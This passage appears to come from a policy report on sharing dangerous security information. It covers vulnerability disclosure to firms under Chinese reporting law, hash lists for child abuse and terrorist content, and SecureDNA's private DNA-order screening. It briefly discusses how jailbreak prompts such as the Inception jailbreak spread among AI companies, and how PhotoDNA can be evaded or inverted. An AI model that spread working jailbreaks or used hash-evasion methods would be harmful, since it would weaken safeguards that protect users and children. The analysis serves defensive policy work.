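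Lawyers and analysts disagree about whom the deadline binds. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, apply it to companies that learn of flaws in products they provide. A firewall maker doesn't provide Windows, so on this reading the rules only encourage it to report what Microsoft tells it. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, argue that the duty also covers products a company uses. They note that regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, software that Alibaba doesn't make. Even the narrower reading may offer little protection, because other laws compel companies to support state security, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*.

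A report to the ministry can reach professional hackers. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares reports with China's national emergency-response centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. That service also runs its own database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Each top-tier supplier must deliver at least 35. A MAPP member with such a quota would have a motive to pass on what it learned, even if it had promised Microsoft not to.

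This could happen outside China too. A former MAPP member told TechCentral that many companies in the program are presumed to have at least informal ties to their own country's security services. Governments may therefore see Microsoft's warnings fairly often, and NDAs are unlikely to prevent that.

The same problem may already have arisen with jailbreaks. CERT/CC told DeepSeek about the Inception jailbreak 50 days before the public heard of it. DeepSeek provides its own chatbot, so even under the narrow reading it would have two days to report a flaw in that chatbot to the ministry. If a jailbreak counts as a flaw under these rules, which is unclear, the ministry was entitled to early details of an attack that also worked on American models. An intermediary could reduce this risk by sending each company only the prompt that works on its own model, without mentioning other models, although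 the company could easily try the prompt on them.

According to Duan and Xie, the rules also bar people who look for flaws in China from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai could report an unpublished flaw in Microsoft's software to Microsoft but not to CERT/CC.

### Later notice and less detail

Microsoft tightened the programme in July 2025 and confirmed the change in August. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code. They would instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). At least a dozen Chinese companies were members and had been getting at least 24 hours' notice.

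Microsoft has since relaxed the timing a little. By December 2025, its rules gave these companies general information six hours ahead and started all new members at six hours too. By July 2026, Microsoft described 24 hours as the starting point for new members with no duty to report, though a summary table in the same rules still listed every new member in the six-hour tier.

With six hours' notice, the patch is public long before a two-day reporting deadline expires. The same was true of 24 hours, so the legal deadline matters only for members told five days or more ahead. Shorter notice still helps against a member that reports at once or leaks on purpose, because attackers have less time before customers can start patching. But a security company with six hours' notice also has less time to understand the flaw, write a signature and test it before the patch is released, and its customers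 are less safe if it doesn't finish.

Members take longer to test a signature when they get a description of an attack instead of its code. They first have to build their own version of the attack, and if they build the wrong one, the signature may miss the real one. A skilled state hacking team can also build the attack from the description, so withholding code probably hinders hurried defenders more than it hinders spies. For a jailbreak, the equivalent of the code is the full prompt. An AI company that gets only a description of the method has to write its own prompts before it can test a classifier, and it may overlook the wording that works.

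Customers of Chinese security products suffer much of this harm. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, told The Wire China that Microsoft has to balance protecting users in China against the risk that its warnings help attackers. Cary still called the restrictions a "fantastic change". When Microsoft excludes members, it also loses the data they send it about attacks. In 2019 it named the Chinese company Qihoo 360 among the top contributors to MAPP, but it removed Qihoo 360 a year later, after the United States imposed export controls on the company. Robert Potter, whose firm advises the American and Australian governments, suggested to TechCentral that sales in China, about 2% of Microsoft's total, could also influence how much Microsoft shares. An intermediary that sold nothing in a member's country would be freer to exclude that member.

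### Marked copies

If 81 companies hold identical files, a leaked file could have come from any of them. The sender can instead mark each copy by varying it slightly and record which company received it. Using one of two forms of the text or code in each of seven places gives 128 versions, enough for all 81 companies. One of TechCentral's sources said Microsoft has used such watermarks in the past, but it is unclear whether the Exchange material of February 2021 carried any.

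A mark can help identify a leaker only if the leaked copy turns up with the mark intact. Auriemma's packet survived because somebody reused it unchanged. An attacker who writes new code from a description leaves nothing to compare, and two members who compare their copies can find and remove the differences. A surviving mark shows whose copy got out, but not whether that company leaked it or a thief took it. Since the sender learns this only after the leak, marking works mostly as a deterrent.

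Marks can also mislead defenders. If a member builds its signature around a detail found only in its own copy, the signature will miss attacks that lack the detail. The sender therefore has to put marks where they don't affect how the attack works, and test every version. Marking a jailbreak is harder, because a small change of wording can stop the prompt from working, and anyone can remove the marks by asking a language model to rephrase the text.

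## Hash databases for child abuse images and terrorist content

Internet companies that want to block images of child sexual abuse exchange hashes, which are codes computed from the images, because possessing or sharing the images themselves is a crime in almost every country. An organisation with legal permission to view the images confirms that each one is illegal, computes its hash and adds the hash to a list. Platforms compare the hashes of uploads with the list, so they can block a known image without holding a copy of it. Companies later applied the method to terrorist propaganda, where people disagree far more about what belongs on the list.

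### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash, computed with a standard function such as MD5, is a fingerprint that only identical files share. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, shares a list of such hashes. But changing a single pixel produces a different hash, according to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, so exact hashes miss resized or compressed copies.

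A perceptual hash changes little when the image changes little. To compare two of them, a program can count the positions at which they differ and declare a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold. Here is an example with 8-bit hashes and a threshold of two:

| Hash | Bits that differ from the listed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 0 | The listed image |
| 10110110 | 1 | Match |
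| 01011101 | 7 | No match |

An eight-bit hash is too short for real use. Of the 256 possible hashes, one is identical to the listed hash, 8 differ from it in one bit and 28 in two. That makes 37 matching hashes, so about one unrelated image in seven would match by chance. Longer hashes make chance matches much rarer, if the hashes of different images are spread fairly evenly over the possible values.

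The most widely used perceptual hash for abuse images is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. In Microsoft's outline of the procedure, the program turns the image grey, lays a grid over it and gives each small square a number. Together, the numbers form a 1,152-bit hash. Each company sets its own threshold for a match, according to Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

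Two companies can use each other's hashes only if they use the same type of hash. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project, begun in 2022, to deal with incompatible hash formats for video. One type of hash cannot be converted into another, so someone has to compute a new one from the original file. An organisation that keeps a hash list therefore has a practical reason to keep the illegal originals too.

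### The lists and who uses them

The largest American list belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that also runs the CyberTipline, the country's reporting centre for child sexual exploitation. American companies must report abuse images they become aware of, but the law doesn't require them to search for any. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives the equivalent figures for the British list.

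| | NCMEC | IWF |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes at the end of 2025 | More than 12.1 million | 3,224,085 |
| Companies with access | 78 | 54 subscribing members |
| Checks on an entry | At least three reviews | A human assessor, with a separate team checking quality |

The two totals overlap because the IWF also shares its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform, as IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* explains.

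Hash matching spares people from looking at the same abuse images repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 48% were unique, and images of one child have appeared in its files more than 1.4 million times over twenty years. Once an analyst has labelled a file, NCMEC's system recognises later copies automatically, so staff can focus on new images, which may show a child who is still in danger.

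However, few companies take part. More than 2,000 have registered to report to NCMEC, but only a little over 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Small platforms may lack the money or staff to run a matching system. In April 2025 the IWF began offering them free access to its list through its Image Intercept tool, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages* (2025).

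Companies also need legal permission to scan their users' files. In the European Union, a temporary exception to privacy law that allowed voluntary scanning expired on 3 April 2026. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% when the same restriction first applied, in December 2020. The hash lists were as good as before, but companies could no longer use them in the EU.

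### How reliable the entries are

A wrong entry does more damage on a shared list than on a single company's list, because every platform that uses the shared list may block the picture or report the person who uploaded it. The platforms cannot find the mistake by inspecting the list, since the hash of a holiday photograph looks like any other hash.

NCMEC therefore paid for an outside check. In late 2023 moderators from Concentrix (2024), a company that reviews online content for other businesses, went to a secure NCMEC site and examined all 538,922 images and videos then on the list. Two moderators independently reviewed each file. They objected to 59, about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the American legal definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

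Experts agree much less often when they judge images that have not been through such a filter. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, ran an experiment with Dutch police reviewers whose daily work is classifying this material. When two reviewers couldn't see earlier votes, they agreed on 89.4% of files. When they could, agreement rose to 97.1%. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

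κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.670 without earlier votes and 0.893 with them. The first value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of files, so the 89.4% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Reviewers disagreed most often about a person's age and about pictures that look harmless alone but belong to a series that shows abuse.

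The higher agreement in the second condition may mean that reviewers helped each other to the right answer or, as Rottier and colleagues warn, that they followed whoever voted first. Moderators in the Concentrix audit could also have followed an earlier judgment, because they knew that NCMEC had already judged every file illegal when it asked them to agree or disagree. Mixing in some lawful images without telling the moderators would have been a stricter test. Still, 59 objections in half a million is a very low number, and NCMEC had probably already left most doubtful files off the list.

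More reviewers would catch more mistakes, but each has to look at the abuse. In the police experiment, the third reviewer's vote revealed disagreement on about 8% of files. One of the organisations that Rottier and colleagues interviewed nevertheless went from three reviewers to two, because it found in its own evaluation that the third added little. Another varies the number, with more checks for pictures of older teenagers, whose age is hard to judge. Varying the number seems sensible, since a third opinion on an obvious case mostly adds to the harm the work does to reviewers.

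### Checking LAION-5B without looking at the images

In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory used these lists to look for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public AI training dataset of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. The dataset came from LAION, a German non-profit, and developers had used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. People had suspected for some time that some of the links led to abuse images, but most American institutions, including Stanford, are not allowed to view such images to check.

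Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported the results. In an interview with Hendrix (2023) for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained how the team went about it:

1. The team began with links that LAION's own software had rated as probably sexual. It sent them to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared its hash with those of known abuse images. Stanford downloaded nothing.
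2. It sent the matching links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully view such material. C3P confirmed the real cases and weeded out false matches and pictures of people whose age was unclear.
3. The dataset's creators had computed a numerical description of each picture's content. The team used these to find entries that resembled the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
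4. For pictures that matched nothing, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in a temporary cloud system. It sent the highest-scoring links to C3P.
5. NCMEC supplied exact hashes, which the team compared with hashes already in the dataset's records.

The PhotoDNA service accepted five requests a second by default. At that speed, checking every link would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which links to check. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported that the team found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, states that the researchers viewed none of the abuse content and reported the matches to NCMEC.

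LAION withdrew the dataset at once, but complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months (LAION, 2024). Under CERT/CC's procedure, LAION would have heard first. A few days' notice would have done little harm, since LAION needed only a day to take the files down. On the other hand, 404 Media reported that an earlier complaint about a suspicious entry had gone unanswered for seven months. Notifying LAION also couldn't have reached everyone who had already downloaded a copy.

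To find the illegal links in the dataset, LAION used 16.2 million hashes from IWF and C3P, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of the pictures that it had computed in early 2023, so it never had to open a link. It found 2,236 matches. If it had removed only those links, anyone with the old version could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other entries from the main cleaned version, published in August 2024, so only about one deleted link in 29,000 was a match.

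LAION and Thiel disagree about how to interpret their counts. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to material known to its partners, and argues that this refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel's report calls its count a significant undercount, and Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found. LAION is right that many of its matches were probably dead links by then. But it used exact hashes, which miss every resized or recompressed copy, and no list can include images that nobody has reported. Its figure therefore doesn't establish how many abuse images the dataset once contained.

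The clean-up did not change the models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easily available until Runway ML withdrew it that same week in August 2024, eight months after the study.

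### False matches, evasion and reconstruction

For years, the usual claim was that PhotoDNA produces at most one false match in 50 billion. The European Commission repeated the figure in 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced it to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how the figure was obtained. The number of false matches it implies depends heavily on whether the 50 billion refers to pictures or to comparisons between a picture and a listed hash. If a service checks a billion pictures a day against 12.1 million hashes, the first reading gives one false match every 50 days, and the second gives about 240,000 a day.

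Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for false matches between unaltered pictures. They began with NeuralHash, a 96-bit perceptual hash that Apple built in 2021 to detect abuse images but decided not to use for that purpose after privacy protests. With an ideal 96-bit hash, one would expect to hash about 280 trillion pictures before two shared a hash. The researchers found several such pairs after hashing about 65,000 photographs of faces. Portraits resemble one another, so their hashes fall within a small part of the available range. PhotoDNA also gave different pictures very similar hashes, after roughly 25,000 to 130,000 pictures, depending on the similarity threshold. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results.

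These experiments don't measure the rate of false accusations. They counted a match between any two of 65,000 pictures, or about two billion possible pairs, as a success, whereas a false alarm on a platform requires a match with a listed image. A person who opens the file can also see that it is harmless, but this check exposes somebody's private photograph to a stranger.

Deliberate attacks are more worrying. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) showed that an attacker can change an image almost invisibly so that PhotoDNA no longer recognises it, or make a harmless picture match a listed one. The attacks worked nearly every time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version in use. Human review limits the damage from a planted false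 match, but it doesn't help against evasion, because reviewers only see pictures that match.

The same researchers recovered the rough shapes of a picture from its PhotoDNA hash, although Microsoft has told users that a hash "is not reversible" and can't be used to recreate an image. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) had already reported approximate reconstructions from PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ, a hash function from Facebook. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) was more reassuring, finding that the three functions resist some attacks when the attacker faces realistic limits. The 2026 work is stronger evidence about PhotoDNA because the researchers had worked out a mathematical description of the function and could attack it directly.

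People who fear that an explicit picture of them as a child is circulating can submit a hash of it to NCMEC's Take It Down service, which passes the hash to participating platforms. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 requests covering 273,000 images and videos. Someone who stole the hashes might recover rough versions of pictures that were never public, and even a blurred outline matters when it shows a victim. An intermediary should therefore protect perceptual hashes as sensitive data. It could also keep the list on its own servers and let platforms send in hashes for comparison, but it would then receive hashes of their users' private pictures. Exact hashes don't leak the picture this way, but they miss altered copies. DNA companies face a similar choice and use cryptography that hides both the list and the query.

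PhotoDNA's designers also relied on secrecy. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but code leaked from one of its many users, and researchers ran it to study how the algorithm behaves. Replacing PhotoDNA would take years, because NCMEC, the IWF and others would have to compute new hashes from millions of original images, and every platform would have to change its software.

### New AI images and the law on testing

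A hash list covers only images that somebody has already found, and an image generator can produce a new one every time. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before, according to The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026). Once an assessor has confirmed such a video, its hash can stop copies but not new videos from the same model. Classifiers can estimate whether an unknown image shows abuse, but they make more mistakes than hash matching, so a person has to check what they flag.

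NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of them after detecting suspected abuse images in AI training data. Those reports contained no information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. More than 182,000 of the remaining reports concerned people who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Amazon's reports were an example of the over-sharing that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, though NCMEC says they improved in early 2026.

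Testing before release whether a model will produce child abuse images can create such images. Viewing or possessing them is a federal crime in the United States, and researchers have no general exemption. 404 Media described two researchers at Purdue University who could do this kind of work only because local police had deputised them, and who had to do it in a secured police facility. An American developer can check its training data against hash lists and study how its model responds to related but lawful requests, but it can't safely test its safeguards by trying to generate the images. Even without abuse images in its training data, a model can produce them by combining what it learned from lawful pictures of children and of adult sex.

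Britain has long made exceptions for particular organisations. The IWF may search for, download and keep abuse images under a written agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor in England and Wales. In November 2025 the government proposed extending this approach to AI. An amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to test whether models can generate abuse images, subject to safeguards.

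An authorised tester could give the developer the prompts and the number of successful attempts without sharing the images. If a developer tests its own model, people outside the company may never learn how badly it did, so there is a good case for having a child-protection organisation repeat at least some of the tests.

### GIFCT and the disputed definition of terrorist content

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the database. Its members add hashes of material found on their own services. The originals stay with the company that found them, and each member decides what to do when an upload matches.

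Abuse images of young children are illegal wherever they appear, but governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism. GIFCT at first tied its list largely to groups under United Nations sanctions. This gave it an outside standard, but that standard covered al-Qaeda and Islamic State and hardly any of the violent far right.

The weakness became plain on 15 March 2019, when a far-right gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day, 1.2 million of them at upload. Users kept re-editing it, and GIFCT members shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions. The gunman was not on any sanctions list. GIFCT then created a procedure for sharing hashes quickly when an attacker films the violence, and first used it after a shooting in Halle, Germany,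 that October. In 2021 it widened the database's scope again to include attackers' manifestos and publications that carry a terrorist group's branding.

Lists of abuse images can grow in scope too. In October 2025 the IWF began grading images that appear to sexualise a child or are linked to known abuse, but that are lawful or that it can't prove illegal. It assessed more than 72,000 in just over two months and intends to share this category with companies. It has kept these images separate from the criminal ones, so a platform could treat them differently.

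With terrorist content, even a correct match doesn't settle whether a post should come down. The same clip can be propaganda on a supporter's account, news on a broadcaster's and evidence of a war crime in a human rights archive. Groups that document the war in Syria have complained for years that platforms delete such evidence. In the 2020 essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar evelyn douek objected that companies were jointly deciding what people may post with too little outside oversight. A user whose video disappears from several platforms may never learn that a shared hash led to the removals.

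GIFCT answers that it shares hashes and labels, not posts or users' data, and that members don't have to remove content that matches. This is a safeguard if members look at the context before they act. But a small platform with few moderators has a strong incentive to delete matches automatically. If platforms do that, the member with the broadest definition of terrorism decides what they remove, much as the most optimistic of several people who share a secret decides for all of them whether to reveal it.

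One way to correct mistakes is to let members dispute entries. Rottier and colleagues describe an unnamed shared database whose members add hashes directly, without a fixed number of reviewers, and can request a second look at any entry they think is wrong. This takes less work than three reviews in advance, but it works only if a member notices the error, and a member that has only the hash can't see the original picture.

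GIFCT publishes yearly transparency reports, and in 2021 the consultancy BSR assessed its effect on human rights. BSR examined GIFCT's rules and governance, while Concentrix looked at every file on NCMEC's list. A file-by-file audit would be harder at GIFCT because the originals are scattered among its members. The auditors would also need an agreed definition to check the files against. A clearinghouse for dangerous AI outputs would have the same difficulty with any category its members define differently. It also couldn't rely on hashes to recognise prompts, because people can reword the same request.

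## DNA synthesis screening with a secret hazard list

Biologists order stretches of DNA online for work on vaccines, cancer treatments and much else, and suppliers build them chemically and ship them to the laboratory. Because the same service could supply parts of a deadly virus, many suppliers first compare each ordered sequence, the string of chemical letters A, C, G and T, with sequences from known pathogens. A complete list of the sequences to refuse would be useful to an attacker, and the orders themselves may contain trade secrets. One screening system, SecureDNA, uses cryptography to compare orders with the list while keeping both private.

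### Why suppliers check orders and customers

In 2002, when researchers first built an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, each base pair (a letter and its partner on the opposite strand) cost more than $10. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, and the number of people with the necessary skills has grown from dozens to many thousands, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

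Screening began to get serious attention in 2006, when a reporter from The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC, describes the episode and explains that such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but a skilled person might use it to rebuild a virus or make an existing microbe more dangerous.

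Suppliers compare both the DNA sequence in an order and the protein it encodes with known hazards. The protein comparison catches some cases that the DNA comparison would miss, because several three-letter groups of DNA can encode the same building block of a protein, so two rather different DNA sequences may produce an identical protein. Suppliers also check whether the customer's institution is legitimate, who is placing the order and whether the stated purpose is plausible. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the risk depends on who orders a sequence and why, as well as on the sequence. For example, a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order DNA that suppliers should not send to a private address.

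### Why the list is a hazard

Baum and colleagues, who built SecureDNA, compare screening to the way printers detect banknotes and block copying. Nobody can do much harm with a printer's description of a banknote, but someone who obtained a list of biological threats could use it to learn what is worth making and what the screening overlooks. The list is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if every entry is already public, because it saves an attacker from having to search for the threats.

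A newly discovered threat is harder to handle. Adding it to a public list reveals that experts consider it a credible weapon, but if it is left off, suppliers may make it for anyone who works out the danger independently.

People disagree about how much the secrecy matters, and SecureDNA itself has been inconsistent. Its documentation calls for protecting the list "at the highest possible level while preserving usability". But *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) describes a possible attack on the list's secrecy, and after learning of it, the SecureDNA team replied that this secrecy was not very important. The team argued that public documents already describe most known hazards, and that secrecy matters mainly for the few new ones not yet widely known. In 2024, every entry in SecureDNA's database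 came from a publicly known hazard.

Sherman and colleagues still consider keeping the list secret an important goal. SecureDNA adds altered versions of many dangerous sequences to its list, and knowing which versions it had chosen would help someone evade the screening. So for known hazards, secrecy mostly protects the choice of variants. Secrecy would matter much more if scientists began to submit threats they had not published.

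### Three ways to organise the screening

Five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a shared screening protocol. The founding announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, commits each member to screening the complete sequence of every gene order against the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public sequence database. Each company runs its own checks, and its experts review the matches, many of which come from harmless genes. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members cover 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. The commitments are voluntary, as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes, so they don't bind suppliers outside the consortium.

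The Common Mechanism is free software that a supplier can run on its own computers. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* traces it to a 2020 proposal by a working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the World Economic Forum. Since February 2024 its home has been IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Common Mechanism's *commec databases* lists four steps:

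1. Compare the order with a custom database of biological risks.
2. Look for proteins from regulated organisms in a large public database.
3. Look for the DNA of regulated organisms in the same way.
4. Compare the order with a database of benign sequences, to help clear harmless matches.

IBBIS publishes the custom databases for the first and last steps, so anyone can inspect them.

SecureDNA began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The SecureDNA Foundation, based in Switzerland, launched the system in late 2022. Its designers include biologists and well-known cryptographers from the United States, Europe, Israel and China, and they took no government money so that they could stay neutral between countries. The supplier's software sends scrambled fragments of each order to SecureDNA's servers, which check them against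 the hazard list and return the result.

| | IGSC protocol | Common Mechanism | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison takes place | At each supplier | On the supplier's computers | On SecureDNA's servers, in scrambled form |
| Who can read the hazard list | The supplier | Anyone | SecureDNA's curators |
| Who decides after a match | The supplier's experts | The supplier | The supplier, or the system itself on benchtop machines |

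Benchtop machines print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier's expert can look at a doubtful order.

Outside biologists can find mistakes in an open list, and a supplier with a copy can keep screening when its internet connection fails. An attacker can also study the list for as long as they like. A central list is easier to keep current, because suppliers with their own copies must each install every update. But suppliers can't check what is on SecureDNA's list, much as internet platforms can't check a list of image hashes. Governments already name regulated pathogens in public, so an open list of them reveals little. The case for secrecy is much stronger for an unpublished threat, which IBBIS couldn't add to a public database without revealing it.

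### Matching without revealing the order or the list

SecureDNA's software cuts each order into overlapping windows, the shortest of which are 30 letters long. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of that length. The system then checks whether any window exactly matches an entry on the list.

Ordinary hashes would not hide the windows, because a computer could hash every possible window and look for matches. Four possible letters in each of 30 places give 4³⁰ windows, or about 1.15 quintillion. At a trillion per second, trying them all would take about two weeks, and the computer could start with the genomes of known viruses. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this for anyone without the key. But a supplier with the key could test guesses against the list, and a database with it could test guesses about customers' orders. SecureDNA therefore gives the key to separate keyservers,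 which apply it to numbers they can't interpret.

Here is the procedure with very small numbers. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder.

1. The supplier's software hashes a window and gets 4.
2. It picks a random blinding exponent, 3, and computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. It sends 18 to the key holder.
3. The key holder raises 18 to the secret key, 7, and returns the remainder, 6.
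4. The software raises 6 to the unblinding exponent, 4. The result is 1,296, which leaves 8.
5. It sends 8 to the database server, which holds the listed sequences in the same keyed form. If 8 is among them, the window is on the list.

The software could have got the same 8 by computing 4⁷ directly, but for that it would have needed the key. The unblinding works because the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. Blinding and unblinding together multiply the exponent by 3 × 4 = 12, which has the same effect as multiplying it by 1. In general, if *M* is the hashed window, *β* the blinding exponent and *k* the key, then

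((*M*^*β*)^*k*)^(1/*β*) = *M*^*k*

The key holder sees only 18 and can't tell which query produced it. A query of 2 with a blinding exponent of 6 would also have given 18. In this example anyone could find the key by trying every possible exponent, but the real system uses numbers far too large for that.

A single key holder would be an obvious target, since a thief with the key could test guesses about both the orders and the list. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several servers with a method called Shamir secret sharing. If the key were 7, for example, three servers could each hold one point on the line 7 + *x*, with values of 8, 9 and 10 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of these points are enough to work out the line and find the key, which is its value at *x* = 0, but a single point is consistent with every possible key.

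The servers can apply the key without putting it together. Their shares are used as exponents, so the arithmetic on them is modulo 11, because the powers repeat every 11 steps. Server 1 doubles its share to get 16, which is 5 modulo 11, and server 2 takes the negative of its share, −9, which is 2. Server 1 then raises the blinded query, 18, to the power 5 and gets 3, while server 2 squares it and gets 2. The supplier's software multiplies the two answers and gets 6, the same result as before.

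Unlike most secrets, the key becomes safer with more holders, because one share is useless alone. Baum and colleagues give the example of five servers, any three of which can apply the key. If each server has a 2% chance of a break-in before the key shares are next changed, a thief has about one chance in 13,000 of getting three shares in time, compared with one in 50 for a single server. The one in 13,000 figure holds only if the break-ins are independent.

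The matching hides the order from SecureDNA, though not from the supplier, which has to read it to make the DNA. It does reveal to the database server how long the order is, which entries it matches, and possibly that two customers ordered some of the same fragments. The server sends back a signed, dated statement that the supplier screened a given number of windows against a particular version of the list. The supplier can later use this to prove that it screened the order, but no software can stop a supplier that wants to make a dangerous sequence.

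An AI company could use the same cryptography to check whether an intermediary has a certain prompt on file without revealing the prompt. A reworded prompt would not match, however. SecureDNA can list many altered sequences in advance, but a request can be phrased in too many ways to list them all.

### What repeated querying could reveal

The supplier learns from each answer whether a certain window is on the list, so it could reconstruct parts of the list from enough answers. If the servers limited queries to a billion a day, trying every possible 30-letter window would take about three million years. But someone who asked only about likely candidates could learn much more from far fewer queries.

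SecureDNA sets a daily limit for each supplier, watches for unusual patterns and can revoke a supplier's access. It also periodically replaces the variants on the list, which makes earlier answers about them less useful. Sherman and colleagues point out that replacing variants doesn't protect the original, unaltered entries.

Sherman and colleagues also found that SecureDNA's servers could not reliably verify which supplier was connecting. Under some conditions, an attacker who controlled a corrupted server could have impersonated a supplier and used up its query allowance. The researchers demonstrated this on their own copy of the system but judged the risk low, because the attacker would first have to get a supplier to connect to the corrupted server. The weakness was in how the servers identified suppliers, not in the mathematics of the blinding, and the SecureDNA team fixed it in version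 1.1.0 after the researchers reported it.

The team says its main defence against such attacks is monitoring with software it has not published, so outsiders have to rely on the team's own account of how well it works. Secrecy may be justified, since an attacker who knew what triggers an alarm could stay just below that threshold, but an independent auditor could still examine the software in confidence.

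### Published test results

Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real orders, totalling 67 million base pairs, from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. About 96% of the orders matched nothing on the test list. Another 2.6% matched only fragments that also occur in harmless organisms. The curators remove such fragments from the working list. In 0.45% of orders, the system detected common laboratory tools that originally came from a regulated organism or a human virus.

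That left 0.86% with a match to a potential hazard. The system would have refused a little under half of these and let the others through with an alert to the supplier. The team estimated fewer than 100 refusals a day worldwide.

The team found no random false alarms. About 6 million of the base pairs stored digital data and had no biological purpose, and the system flagged none of them. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. Counting all these refusals as correct is fairly generous, because 18% of the genes with a hazard match came from relatives of the listed viruses. Most of these relatives can also cause disease, so a laboratory that works with them should have a permit anyway. But the system would still have refused a researcher's legitimate order for their genes.

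Hardly any real orders come from attackers, so they mainly show how often a system inconveniences innocent customers. To find out how many hazards the tools catch, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several tools a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences that NIST considered dangerous (its sensitivity) and correctly classified more than 97% of all sequences (its accuracy).

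When the tools disagreed, usually only one differed from the others, often because its developers defined a "sequence of concern" differently. Some apparent misses therefore reflected disagreement about what belongs on the list. The test also covered only baseline screening. Similarity to known sequences is a less reliable sign of danger when AI tools have redesigned a protein.

### Who maintains the list and who gets exemptions

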